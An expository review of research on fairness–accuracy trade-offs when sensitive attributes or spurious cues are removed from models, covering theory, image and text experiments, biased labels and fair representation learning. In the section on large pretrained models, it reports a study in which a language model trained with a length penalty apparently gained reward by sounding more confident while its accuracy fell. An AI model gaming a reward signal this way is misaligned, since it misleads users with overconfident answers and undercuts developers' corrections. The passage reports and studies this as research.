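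They then test it on two cases with inputs (0, 2, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 1). Again s is 1 in both, and the labels are 1 and 0. The core model predicts 0 for both, which gives a mean squared error of 0.50. The full model predicts −1/3 for both and has an error of 0.94, so removing s helps.

The result would reverse if z₃ raised s instead of lowering it. The training data would be the same, and on the test cases (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), s would still be 1 and the labels would still be 1 and 0. But the full model's error would be 0.22 and the core model's 0.50, so removing s would now do harm.

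Removing the cue can raise the error even when the label and the cue depend on different core features. Ruling this out requires a further condition, such as test inputs that vary equally and independently in every direction. At the other extreme, if the cue is a multiple of the label, removing it never reduces the error.

Removing s may make a model less accurate on average, but it never makes the model more vulnerable to tampering with s. If someone can change s while leaving the core features alone, the full model's error under the worst such change is at least as large as the core model's.

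### Experiments with small labelled sets

Khani and Liang then trained models on three tasks that break the assumptions of their theory. Two used neural networks with one hidden layer of 128 units:

- **Double-MNIST.** Each image shows two handwritten digits side by side, and the task is to name the left one. The right digit is the same in about 90% of images. The cue is the right digit's label, given as an extra input.
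- **CelebA.** The task is to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph is wearing lipstick. The cue is an extra input recording whether the person is wearing earrings.

The networks had only 1,000 labelled examples. Removing the cue deleted the extra input but left the image intact, so the right digit or the earrings were still visible.

The third task was to recognise toxic comments on Wikipedia, using logistic regression and 500 labelled comments. The cue was a set of 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "black". The researchers removed these terms by replacing each one with a placeholder.

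| Test group | Share of test data | With the cue | Cue removed | Cue removed, with self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-MNIST, all | 100% | 92.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Digits match | 90% | 96.6% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Digits differ | 10% | 53.4% | 64.1% | 56.7% |
| CelebA, all | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
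| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Toxic comments, all | 100% | 90.1% | 89.0% | 89.6% |

*Accuracy, averaged over 50 runs.*

Average accuracy fell by about one point or less, but accuracy for some groups changed far more. On CelebA, it rose by 25.8 points for people wearing only earrings and fell by 10.9 points for people wearing both. On the comments, it fell by 40 points for toxic comments containing "gay" and rose by 19 points for non-toxic ones. Removal also narrowed the largest gap between identity terms in accuracy on toxic comments, from 70.1 points to 28.4.

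The models with the cue relied on it heavily. When the researchers set the cue to its least favourable value for each test case, their accuracy dropped to 47.3% on Double-MNIST, 66.7% on CelebA and 74.9% on the comments.

On Double-MNIST, the gap between the two models shrank as the number of labelled examples grew. This is good evidence against the view that removal discards real information, at least in this task, because more examples can teach a network to read the left digit better but cannot restore information that the remaining inputs lack.

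The evidence against the first view, that the lost accuracy was never real, is much weaker. The test data had the same correlations as the training data, and removing the cue helped the groups for which it was misleading. With every group in the table weighted equally, removing the cue raises accuracy from 75.0% to 79.5% on Double-MNIST and from 73.3% to 77.6% on CelebA. A shortcut that inflates the in-distribution score would produce the same pattern. The theory shows that removal can raise the error even when the cue and the label are unrelated in the test data, but these experiments do not include such a case.

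The accuracy loss on the toxic comment task also has several explanations. The same comment may be toxic about one group and harmless about another, so the placeholder hides information the label depends on. Khani and Liang also found biased labels, including a comment that raters had marked as toxic for stating that a user was gay. They conclude that part of the loss is inherent.

### Beyond a shortage of examples

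The minimum-norm theory applies when there are fewer training examples than features. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) shows that a linear regression model can also rely on a redundant cue when examples outnumber features. In the paper's setup, the label depends only on the core features and random noise, and the spurious features are correlated with the core ones. Bombari and Mondelli measure reliance by replacing the core features with unrelated ones and checking whether the prediction still follows the original label.

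With no penalty on the weights and far more examples than features, this reliance is close to zero. Developers often add a penalty proportional to the sum of squared weights because it can lower the error on new data. Bombari and Mondelli proved that the penalty with the lowest in-distribution error lies in a range where reliance is positive and still increases with the penalty. Much as in the two-feature example, spreading weight over several correlated inputs gives a smaller squared penalty than concentrating it on one. Tuning a model for the best in-distribution score can therefore make it use an unnecessary cue. The theorem does not compare this model with one trained without the cue, so it does not establish how much accuracy would be lost by removing the cue.

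A weak shortcut might also make the core features easier to learn. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) reports that relatively small amounts of bias in the training data improved accuracy on a fair test set. It conjectures that an easy pattern helps gradient descent find a better solution. In the XOR model, the shortcut instead hindered learning of the core feature, so the effect probably depends on how strong the shortcut is.

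### Recovering the accuracy with unlabelled data

If the lost accuracy comes from the choice between rules that fit the data, a developer may be able to recover it without giving the final model the cue. Khani and Liang adapted a method called robust self-training, which other researchers had developed to protect models against small malicious changes to their inputs. It has three steps:

1. Train a full model on the labelled examples, with the cue.
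2. Use the full model to label a large set of unlabelled examples for which the cue is known.
3. Train a new model, without the cue, on both the real labels and the full model's labels.

In the two-feature example, the full model predicts 2z₁ + αz₂. Given an unlabelled case with z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1, it assigns the label α. The new model must fit both this case and the original example, so its weights become 2 and α. It then makes the same predictions as the full model without using s. Khani and Liang proved that this holds throughout their linear setting if there are more unlabelled examples than features.

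With 50,000 unlabelled images, self-training recovered the whole average loss in accuracy on Double-MNIST and 0.7 of the 1.0 points lost on CelebA. It recovered about half of the loss on the comments, which fits the paper's conclusion that some of that loss was inherent.

Changing the deleted column does not affect the new model, but the model is not necessarily independent of what the column recorded. In the linear case, it has learned to reconstruct the cue's contribution from the core features. On Double-MNIST, self-training lowered accuracy on images with two different digits from 64.1% to 56.7%, bringing back much of the old error along with the old accuracy. On CelebA, accuracy for people wearing only earrings barely changed, at 58.7% with self-training and 59.1% without. If the deleted column is race, the method can produce a model that never receives race as an input but approximates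 its effect through proxies. Whether that counts as removing race depends on why the developers wanted to remove it.

*In-N-Out* (2020) found that giving a model extra information as an input improved its in-distribution accuracy but could reduce accuracy on shifted real-world data. Training the model first to predict that information improved accuracy on shifted data, and adding self-training combined the benefits of both methods.

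### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Real data usually contain several spurious features. Khani and Liang give an example with y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and two spurious features, s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃. The one training example again shows only z₁.

With both cues, s₁ and s₂, available, the minimum-norm model gives z₁, s₁ and s₂ a weight of 2/3 each, so it predicts 2z₁ − 2z₂ − 2z₃. Without s₂, the weights on z₁ and s₁ rise to 1, and the prediction becomes 2z₁ − 3z₂. The error for people who differ in z₂ grows from 4z₂ to 5z₂, while the error for people who differ in z₃ falls from 4z₃ to 2z₃. Removing both cues would leave errors of 2z₂ and 2z₃.

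They found the same on CelebA when they started with both hair colour and earrings as extra inputs. Removing hair colour lowered accuracy for people wearing only earrings from 37.0% to 33.3%. Accuracy under the least favourable value of the earrings input fell from 68.5% to 66.7%.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues found much larger effects with better-known methods in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). They built UrbanCars, the car dataset described earlier, in which the background and a nearby object each match the type of car in 95% of training images. They measured how far accuracy dropped when the background, the object or both didn't match.

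| Training | Cues labelled in training | In-distribution accuracy | Drop, background wrong | Drop, object wrong | Drop, both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Balancing by discarding images | Object | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
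| Last Layer Ensemble | None | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

*Drops are in percentage points from in-distribution accuracy; a negative drop is a gain.*

When group DRO had labels for only one cue, the accuracy drop for that cue shrank, but the drop for the other more than doubled. Balancing the data for the nearby object almost quadrupled the drop for the background. This is a practical example of the warning about balanced data, since the developers balanced only the cue they had thought of.

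The last row shows Li and colleagues' proposed remedy. It gives one network several final layers, each trained on images altered to disrupt one cue, and trains a classifier that sets how much weight each layer gets. It needs no labels for individual images, but the developers must know which kinds of cue to disrupt.

### Why a group can lose although no cue grows stronger

The gap can widen even if the network has not come to rely more on the remaining cue. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses a linear classifier that adds up the evidence from a core feature and several cues. Suppose the core feature has a strength of 3, the background 2 and a watermark 4. For a picture with a misleading watermark and a typical background, the total is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, and the classifier is right. If training makes it ignore the background, the total is 3 − 4 = −1, and the classifier is wrong. The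 watermark counts for no more than before, but pictures like this have lost a cue that supported the right answer.

When both cues in a picture are misleading, the total rises from −3 to −1. Alavi proved that in this model neutralising more cues never lowers worst-group accuracy, even when it harms other groups. Developers also need not neutralise every cue, because all groups are classified correctly once the core feature outweighs the remaining cues combined. The UrbanCars results fit this account fairly well. Group DRO with labels for one cue worsened the drop for the other cue but reduced the drop when both cues were misleading.

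Alavi also tested the prediction on bird photographs in which the background and a watermark both suggested the class, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Training the network to ignore the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on photographs where only the watermark was misleading. Training it to ignore the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on photographs where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy was 66.5% with standard training. It rose to 93.4% or 85.8% when the network ignored one cue, depending on which cue, and to 98.2% when it ignored both.

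The effects can be larger when there are more cues and the core feature is weaker. Alavi added eight artificial cues to a task of telling cats from dogs and trained a network to ignore four of them. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points in groups where only the other four cues were misleading.

### Large pretrained models

Pretraining on very large collections does not reliably prevent this trade. Li and colleagues tested SWAG, a model trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, by fitting only a new final layer on ImageNet. Compared with the same architecture trained on ImageNet alone, SWAG's accuracy dropped less on drawings and other artistic versions of objects (19.8 points instead of 50.4) but more on mismatched backgrounds (10.4 points instead of 5.4). When Alavi repeated the bird experiment with CLIP, a large model trained on images and their captions, all the average changes were in the predicted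 direction.

A similar problem arises in language models when developers correct the reward. Developers often train a model to write answers that a second model, the reward model, scores highly, but reward models may give longer answers higher scores whatever their quality. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty for length. As they increased the penalty, the average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

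Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues argue that once the model could no longer gain reward through length, it did so by sounding confident. The rise in confidence fits this explanation, but the experiment does not rule out that shorter answers are themselves less accurate. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that corrections for length can also overshoot, leading reward models to prefer short wrong answers to correct ones.

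These tests support the claim that suppressing one cue can shift errors elsewhere, including in large models. They do not test the minimum-norm explanation. Testing it would require removing a redundant cue from a large model and checking whether the accuracy loss disappears as the amount of labelled data increases.

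## The view that the loss is measured against biased records

When the test records are biased, a model can score as less accurate because its answers are better than the recorded ones. Amazon's hiring tool, described earlier, learned from past decisions that favoured men, so a fairer tool might have matched those decisions less often.

Records can be biased in at least two ways. Under label bias, the recorded labels are wrong more often for one group. Under selection bias, the labels may be right, but some kinds of people, such as the successful members of one group, are missing from the data.

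### A worked example

Suppose 100 men and 100 women applied for a job. In each group, 40 people could do it, and a test score shows exactly which ones. The recruiters labelled every man correctly but marked 24 of the 40 capable women as unsuitable.

A model with both test score and sex as inputs makes the fewest errors on these records by accepting the 40 men who passed the test and no women, since only 16 of the 40 women who passed have a positive label. If a developer deletes sex, the model can only separate those who passed from those who failed. It then accepts all 80 people who passed, because 56 of them have a positive label.

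| Inputs | Accepted | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score and sex | 40 men, no women | 92% | 80% |
| Test score only | 40 men, 40 women | 88% | 100% |

Removing sex from the model's inputs appears to lower accuracy by four points but actually raises it by twenty. The recorded base rates for the two sexes are 40% and 16%. By the base-rate theorem, if a model accepts men and women equally often, its error rates for the two groups, measured against the records, must add up to at least 24 points. The model without sex has exactly that total, and all of these errors are cases in which the recruiters made the wrong decision.

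The bias has to be strong to reverse the ranking. If the recruiters had mislabelled 16 capable women instead of 24, most women who passed the test would have a positive label. Both models would accept all of them and be 92% accurate on the records. The model that uses sex would still give capable women a score of 60% and capable men 100%, which would matter if the company had only 40 places.

The same records could also arise without label bias. Perhaps the test predicted job performance less accurately for women, and 24 of the 40 women who passed really could not do the job. The recorded labels would then be correct, and the fall in accuracy from 92% to 88% would be a real loss. Because the records are the same in both cases, anyone who attributes the fall to biased labels needs other evidence.

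### Testing against unbiased labels

Researchers rarely have correct labels to compare with biased ones, so Wick, Panda and Tristan simulated the bias in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019). They generated some of their data and took the rest from COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending. They treated the COMPAS labels as correct and added bias to a copy. They then trained models on the biased labels and tested them against both sets of labels.

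They compared standard training with three methods that push a model towards demographic parity. Their own method adds a penalty that needs no labels, so they could compute it on a large set of unlabelled people:

penalty = η × (average score in one group − average score in the other)²

The constant η sets the weight of the penalty. The fairer models sometimes had lower F1 scores than the standard model when measured against the biased labels, but they had higher scores against the unbiased labels, and this advantage grew with the amount of label bias.

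Much of this result follows from the assumption that the unbiased labels do not depend on group membership, which Wick and colleagues call "we're all equal". They built it into the invented data and selected COMPAS test cases so that it held there too. They concede that the argument can look circular, but point out that a model that guesses at random also satisfies parity, so parity alone does not guarantee accuracy. On COMPAS data that broke the assumption, the fair methods raised accuracy on the unbiased labels only when the added label bias was large enough. With less added bias, these methods lowered accuracy even on the unbiased labels.

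*ABCFair* (2024), a comparison of fairness methods, found the same reversal on a school-performance dataset with both biased and unbiased labels. The researchers trained every model on the biased labels. Fairer models were less accurate on biased test labels and more accurate on unbiased ones. The methods that seemed to offer the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so a comparison on biased records can favour the wrong method.

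### Health costs as a measure of need

Accurate labels can still measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, examined a widely used commercial algorithm that helps health systems choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's health care costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Because of unequal access to care, health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting this would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

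Cost looked like a good stand-in for medical need by some measures of predictive accuracy. But a model that ranked patients by illness could choose patients better even if it predicted costs less accurately. Unlike in the recruiting example, the researchers could check the label against outside evidence, in this case signs of uncontrolled illness. The remedy is also different, because deleting race from the inputs would leave the model predicting costs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, which returns to the same case, reports that Obermeyer's team showed that predicting a more direct measure of medical need instead can improve both accuracy and equity.

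### When a fairness constraint recovers the best model

When biased labels cannot be replaced, a fairness constraint can sometimes compensate for their bias. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, studied this for a developer who cares only about accuracy. Their main result concerns equal opportunity, which requires the same true positive rate in every group but, unlike equalized odds, does not constrain the false positive rate.

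They assume that the best possible classifier accepts the same share of each group and has the same error rate η in both, with its errors scattered evenly. A share r of people belong to the disadvantaged group. The biased records omit some of that group's members and turn a share ν of its positive labels into negative ones. Blum and Stangl proved when the best classifier for the true labels is also the one with the fewest errors on the biased records, among those that satisfy equal opportunity on those records. If there is label bias but nobody is missing, the condition is

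(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

In the recruiting example, r is 0.5, η is 0 and ν is 0.6, so the left side is 0.4 and the condition holds. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. The recruiters mislabelled capable women at random, so the correct model still accepts all 16 women with a positive label. Its recorded true positive rate is 100% for women, as it is for men.
2. A model that accepts no women has a true positive rate of 0% for them. Under equal opportunity, it would have to reject every man with a positive label too.
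3. Rejecting everyone causes 56 errors on the records, while the correct model causes 24. The correct model wins.

The constraint uses the accurately labelled group to correct for bias in the other group's labels. It fails if the labels are too noisy or the disadvantaged group is too large. With r at 0.5, η at 0.3 and ν at 0.9, the left side is −0.23, and the constrained model with the fewest recorded errors rejects everyone. If the disadvantaged group makes up at most a third of the population and η is below 0.25, the constraint works however strong the bias is, as long as some positive labels survive.

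Unlike equal opportunity, equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, and this makes it fail under label bias. In the example, 24 of the 84 women with a negative label are capable. The correct model accepts them, so it appears to have a false positive rate of 29% for women and 0% for men, and equalized odds rules it out.

Demographic parity fails when people are missing from the records. Suppose half of each group is qualified, but the records omit half of the qualified people in one group. The correct model then accepts half of the recorded people in the complete group and a third in the other, which violates parity. Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity under label bias, but that conclusion does not hold in the recruiting example, where nobody is missing and the correct model accepts 40 people from each group.

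Another option is to give more weight to the positive examples from the disadvantaged group, until positives make up the same share of both groups. In the example the weight is 3.5, so the 16 women with positive labels count as 56, outweighing the 24 mislabelled ones, and the model accepts all 40. Blum and Stangl proved that this reweighting corrects either kind of bias when it occurs alone. It can fail when both occur, because if enough unqualified members of the group are also missing, the share of positives looks normal and reweighting changes nothing.

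*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extended the theorem to other constraints and kinds of data. For equal opportunity, the extended theorem requires the most accurate classifier to be fair and robust, and the bias must still meet certain conditions. Blum and Stangl's proof also assumes equal base rates and lets the classifier use or infer group membership. It therefore supports constraining a model's predictions rather than hiding the sensitive attribute from the model.

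### The remedy has to match the bias

Correcting for the wrong bias can make a model unfair in a new way. In a further experiment, Wick and colleagues kept label bias at 20% and also made positive examples from the protected group rarer in the training data. Standard training produced a model that was unfair to that group. Reweighting the examples, or computing the parity penalty on the skewed training data, overcorrected and made the model unfair to the other group. Computing the penalty on unlabelled people kept acceptance rates nearly equal and gave higher accuracy than standard training, even when accuracy was measured against the biased labels. But this method had an advantage, because the unlabelled people were a representative sample.

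*How to be fair?* (2024), which re-examines this work, reports that reweighting corrects selection bias but not label bias. Blum and Stangl's weights, however, do correct label bias under their assumptions. Whether reweighting works therefore depends on how the data became biased.

The same difficulty arises in testing. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that comparing a model's performance across groups may be invalid under selection bias unless the evaluators state how the selection worked. If the chance of being in the data depends on both the outcome and group membership, then even with the best possible model for the selected data, the same predicted risk may correspond to different actual risks for different groups in the whole population.

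### Biased labels in image models

Recent experiments suggest that label bias can do more damage than a shortage of data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) added increasing amounts of label bias to several datasets. Each time, this widened the gap in true positive rates between groups more than removing members of the disadvantaged group from the training data did. Most of the harm fell on the disadvantaged group, whose true positive rate changed sharply.

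In medical image segmentation, a network outlines a tumour or an organ. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) compared "silver-standard" outlines with "gold-standard" ones, which it treated as correct, and found that the silver-standard outlines were systematically biased by age. It calls the effect of scoring a network against these outlines a "biased ruler". Training on the biased outlines amplified the bias, even when the training data were balanced by age. Younger patients' tumours were also 66% larger and more varied in size, a difference that correct outlines would not remove.

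Developers usually have no gold standard to check labels against. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) looked for suspect labels by comparing the outlines in the training data with the network's own confident predictions. This indicated how common the errors were and their direction, which the usual score for overlap between two outlines did not. They also found that label bias affects how easily the groups can be told apart in the network's representation, and they used that group information to reduce the bias instead of erasing the information. But their correction requires developers to know which group has the cleaner labels.

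A model of the bias can help even if it is only partly correct. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) used the CelebA portraits, whose labels for "mouth slightly open" are often inconsistent. Training on cleaned labels raised the F1 score, measured against the cleaned labels, by 10.18%. Training on the original labels achieved part of that gain when combined with a model of how the labelling errors depended on whether the person was smiling, had high cheekbones or appeared in a blurry photograph.

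### Four public programmes

Some researchers have found that models can be made fairer with almost no loss of accuracy, even when accuracy is measured against the recorded labels. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four settings in which a programme can help only a fixed number of people, buildings or projects. They measured accuracy by precision, the share of those selected that turned out to have the predicted problem. They measured fairness by the gap between groups in the true positive rate.

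Without adjustment, the gaps in true positive rate were large. In the mental health programme, the rate was about 50% higher for white people than for others. Rodolfa and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each group so that the true positive rates matched while the total number selected stayed the same. They used earlier data to decide how many to select from each group, then tested those numbers on later data. The gaps shrank greatly, and average precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any setting.

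They suggest that this is possible because many candidates near the cut-off have almost the same risk. If a programme replaces 50 people who have a 56% chance of needing help with 50 who have a 55% chance, it will reach an average of only half a person fewer who needs help. They expect larger losses where a programme can serve more of the population or where the data are much less predictive for one group.

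This method uses the sensitive attribute to set the cut-offs. In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) tested the effect of leaving the attribute out in the same four settings.

| Programme | Sensitive attribute | Share with the problem | Number selected | Effect of leaving the attribute out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach after jail, Kansas | Race | 12% | 500 | Slightly less fair on average |
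| Housing inspections, San Jose | Neighbourhood income | 43% | 500 | No effect on fairness or precision |
| Preventing school dropout, El Salvador | Being over-age for the school year | 25% | 10,000 | Fairer, with a moderate loss of precision |
| Crowdfunding for schools, United States | School poverty | 24% | 1,000 | Somewhat fairer |

Leaving the attribute out did not close the gap in any of the four cases. The loss of precision also depends on the method. Separate cut-offs lost little, but when Lamba and colleagues instead searched existing crowdfunding models for one that was already fair, they lost nearly half the precision.

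These studies measured both fairness and precision on recorded outcomes, so they do not show that the records were biased. Whatever the quality of the labels, their results weaken the assumption that fairness must reduce precision. The studies could also miss some unfairness. Lamba and colleagues warn that if a label such as an arrest records crime less accurately for one group than for another, equal true positive rates on that label can hide unequal treatment.

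### When the inputs are worse for one group

Inputs can be less reliable for one group even if the labels are correct. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with exam scores that have a standard deviation of 1. In the privileged group, unqualified people score 0 on average and qualified people score 4, so the most accurate pass mark is 2. In the other group, the averages are 1 and 4, and the most accurate pass mark is 2.5.

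If half of each group is qualified, these marks wrongly fail 2.3% of qualified people in the privileged group and 6.7% in the disadvantaged group. Lowering the disadvantaged group's mark to 2 reduces its figure to 2.3%, which satisfies equal opportunity. But 15.9% of unqualified people in that group then pass, up from 6.7%, and the group's overall error rate rises from 6.7% to 9.1%.

Now suppose that unqualified people in the disadvantaged group also scored 0 on average. A pass mark of 2 would then be both the fair and the most accurate choice. Dutta and colleagues proved that such ideal data always exist in their setting, and they argue that researchers should measure accuracy against ideal data instead of biased data.

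The theorem supports this view less than it may seem to. Ideal data always exist, so their existence is not evidence that a particular dataset is biased. The ideal data are also not unique, as Dutta and colleagues acknowledge, so choosing among them requires further assumptions about what a fair world would look like. A pass mark of 2 also still admits more unqualified people in the actual world.

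Better information can reduce the real loss of accuracy. Suppose the disadvantaged group takes a second exam, on which unqualified people score 1 on average and qualified people score 2. Combining the two scores lowers the error rate of the fair rule from 9.1% to 7.3%. More generally, Dutta and colleagues proved that an extra input makes qualified and unqualified people easier to separate if and only if it adds information about the label that the existing inputs don't provide.

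The sensitive attribute can sometimes supply part of that information. In the colorectal cancer data that Zink and colleagues studied, 5.9% of Black participants reported a family history of the disease, compared with 8.4% of white participants, even though cancer was slightly more common among Black participants. Black participants were also less likely to know their family history. Among people of the same age, a reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% for white participants and made no detectable difference for Black participants.

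A model without race has to give family history the same weight for everyone. It therefore lowers a Black patient's predicted risk too much when no family history is recorded, and it underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race, and letting the weight on family history differ by race, raised the AUROC only from 0.606 to 0.613. As in Khor and colleagues' study of cancer recurrence, the change was clearer in who was flagged as higher risk. Black participants made up 69.1% of the cohort, and their share of the higher-risk half rose from 66.1% to 74.4%.

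Deleting race makes the decisions worse in the cancer data because race helps the model allow for errors in an input. In the recruiting example, the errors were in the labels, and deleting sex improved the decisions because the model could no longer use it to copy those errors. Zink and colleagues caution that adjusting for race may not help if the label is biased. Their label was a cancer diagnosis, and the difference in the value of family history persisted when they defined the diagnosis in other ways. If the label had been spending on cancer care, adding race could have lowered Black patients' scores by reproducing the gap in spending.

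## Whether accuracy should be measured on the same population or a different one

Suppose two hospitals each see 100 men and 100 women with the same unclear shadow on an X-ray. At the first hospital, 70 of the men and 30 of the women have a disease. A model that uses the patient's sex flags the men, clears the women and is right 70% of the time. A model that isn't given the patient's sex has to give everyone the same answer, so it is right 50% of the time. At the second hospital, 40 of the men and 60 of the women have the disease. The same model that uses sex is right only 40% of the time there, while the model without it is still right 50% of the time. Removing sex from the inputs therefore lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points at the first hospital and raises it by 10 at the second.

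The explanations of the lost accuracy differ partly because they rely on different tests. People who think the lost accuracy was never real are thinking of something like the second hospital, or the patients in the chest-drain study who had no drain. Others think removal discards real information, and they are thinking of the first hospital, where sex does help to predict the disease. Correcting biased labels also changes the test, because it changes the right answers for the same patients. The explanation based on how models learn depends less on the choice of test, because a badly trained model can lose accuracy at both hospitals.

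*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) finds the same split in research on fairness between groups. Some researchers want to equalise a rate, such as the share of positive predictions, and accept some loss of accuracy. Others want the best accuracy for every group on data like the training data. Still others treat the training data as biased and want the best accuracy for every group on data without that bias.

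Fair representation learning began as a way to equalise positive predictions, and researchers later applied it to the other two aims. Several large comparisons on in-distribution tests found no consistent improvement over standard training. On tests from a shifted distribution, the method succeeded with simple coloured digits but failed on CIFAR-S, a collection of small photographs, some of which are grey.

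### When a dataset is biased

To explain these results, Jones and colleagues divide the information in an image into two parts. The disease features, X_Z, are what the disease itself causes, such as the appearance of a skin lesion. The sensitive features, X_A, are what the sensitive attribute causes, such as the colour of the surrounding skin. A dataset is unbiased if the sensitive features do not help to predict the label Y once the disease features are known:

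P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z)

At the first hospital in the opening example, sex helps predict the disease even when the shadow is known, so the data are biased in this sense. The disease may really be more common in men, so calling the data biased does not imply that anyone did something wrong.

Three kinds of difference between groups can make a dataset biased. Jones and colleagues illustrate them with a chest X-ray task in which sex is the sensitive attribute:

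- **Prevalence.** A larger share of the men than of the women in the dataset have the disease.
- **Presentation.** Doctors diagnose one sex later, so the same disease looks more severe in that sex's X-rays.
- **Annotation.** Doctors apply different criteria to the two sexes, so patients with the same disease receive different labels.

Each of these kinds of difference can be something a model should learn or something it should ignore. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example of both for each kind.

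| Difference | A model should learn it | A model should ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people. | Unequal access to skin clinics changes how common a disease appears to be among patients of each race. |
| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast density differs. | Referral policies differ between places, so patients in one place have their scans at a later stage. |
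| Annotation | Doctors take age into account when they distinguish osteoporosis from similar diseases. | Software that extracts labels from doctors' reports makes more mistakes in one language than in another. |

A higher rate of Alzheimer's disease among older patients and a higher rate of skin disease among patients of one race look the same in a table of images and labels. To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs to know how the data came about. Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether the difference would still exist in an unbiased setting where people might use the model. If so, an in-distribution test is appropriate. If not, the model needs a test on data without the difference, and such data may not exist.

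The remedy also depends on the type of difference. *No Fair Lunch* recommends standard training for differences that a model should learn, sometimes with the sensitive attribute as an extra input. For unfair differences in prevalence, it suggests rebalancing, collecting more data or fair representation learning. Unfair differences in annotation may require consistent new labels. For unfair differences in presentation, the paper identifies no general remedy except better data.

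Enforcing the wrong kind of invariance can make a model less accurate than standard training would. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) proves that a representation that predicts the label can satisfy only the kind of invariance that matches how the data arose. In one of its experiments, on a version of Colored MNIST in which the label determines the image, accuracy was 21.3% for a method that keeps the relation from representation to label constant across settings, which was lower than with standard training.

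### Why removal cannot be both effective and harmless

Fair representation learning has two goals: to remove all information about group membership and to keep as much other information as possible. Jones and colleagues turn these goals into two conditions. Let R_std be the representation that standard training produces and R_fair the one from which the attribute A has been removed. Removal is effective if, in the training data,

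I(A; R_std) > I(A; R_fair) = 0

so that standard training would have encoded the attribute and the new method does not. Removal is harmless if, in the test data,

I(Y; R_fair) = I(Y; X_Z, X_A)

so that the representation still holds everything the image reveals about the label. Jones and colleagues proved that both conditions cannot hold when the training and test data have the same distribution. The proof has four steps:

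1. If removal is effective, standard training must have encoded the sensitive attribute. A well-trained network keeps only the features that help it to predict the label, so the sensitive features must help. The training data are therefore biased.
2. A representation that reveals nothing about the group cannot use the sensitive features. It therefore holds at most I(Y; X_Z) bits about the label.
3. By the chain rule, the whole image holds I(Y; X_Z) + I(Y; X_A | X_Z) bits. Removal can be harmless only if the second term is zero, which means that the test data are unbiased.
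4. If the two distributions are the same, they cannot be biased in training and unbiased in testing.

The proof covers all three kinds of difference and any network architecture. Unlike Zhao and Gordon's theorem about base rates, it does not establish a minimum loss. "Harmless" refers to information rather than accuracy. A representation can lose information about the label without changing any yes-or-no decision, as in the earlier example of two groups with risks of 80% and 60%.

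Jones and colleagues' main assumption, made in the first step, is that standard training uses exactly the features it needs, as it might with unlimited data. They acknowledge that a network with too little data or training may also use sensitive features that do not help. Removing those features could improve accuracy even on an in-distribution test, though the researchers doubt this is common for large networks trained on large datasets.

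The proof also assumes that in unbiased data the disease features reveal nothing about the group. This is true in the paper's simplest causal diagram, but it does not follow from the definition of unbiased data. Suppose a disease is equally common in men and women and always visible on an X-ray, but looks different in each sex. Sex adds nothing to what the X-ray shows about the disease, so the data are unbiased. A standard network might still represent the two appearances differently, which would reveal the sex of ill patients. Another network could represent them the same way, which would remove the information about sex without losing any about the disease.

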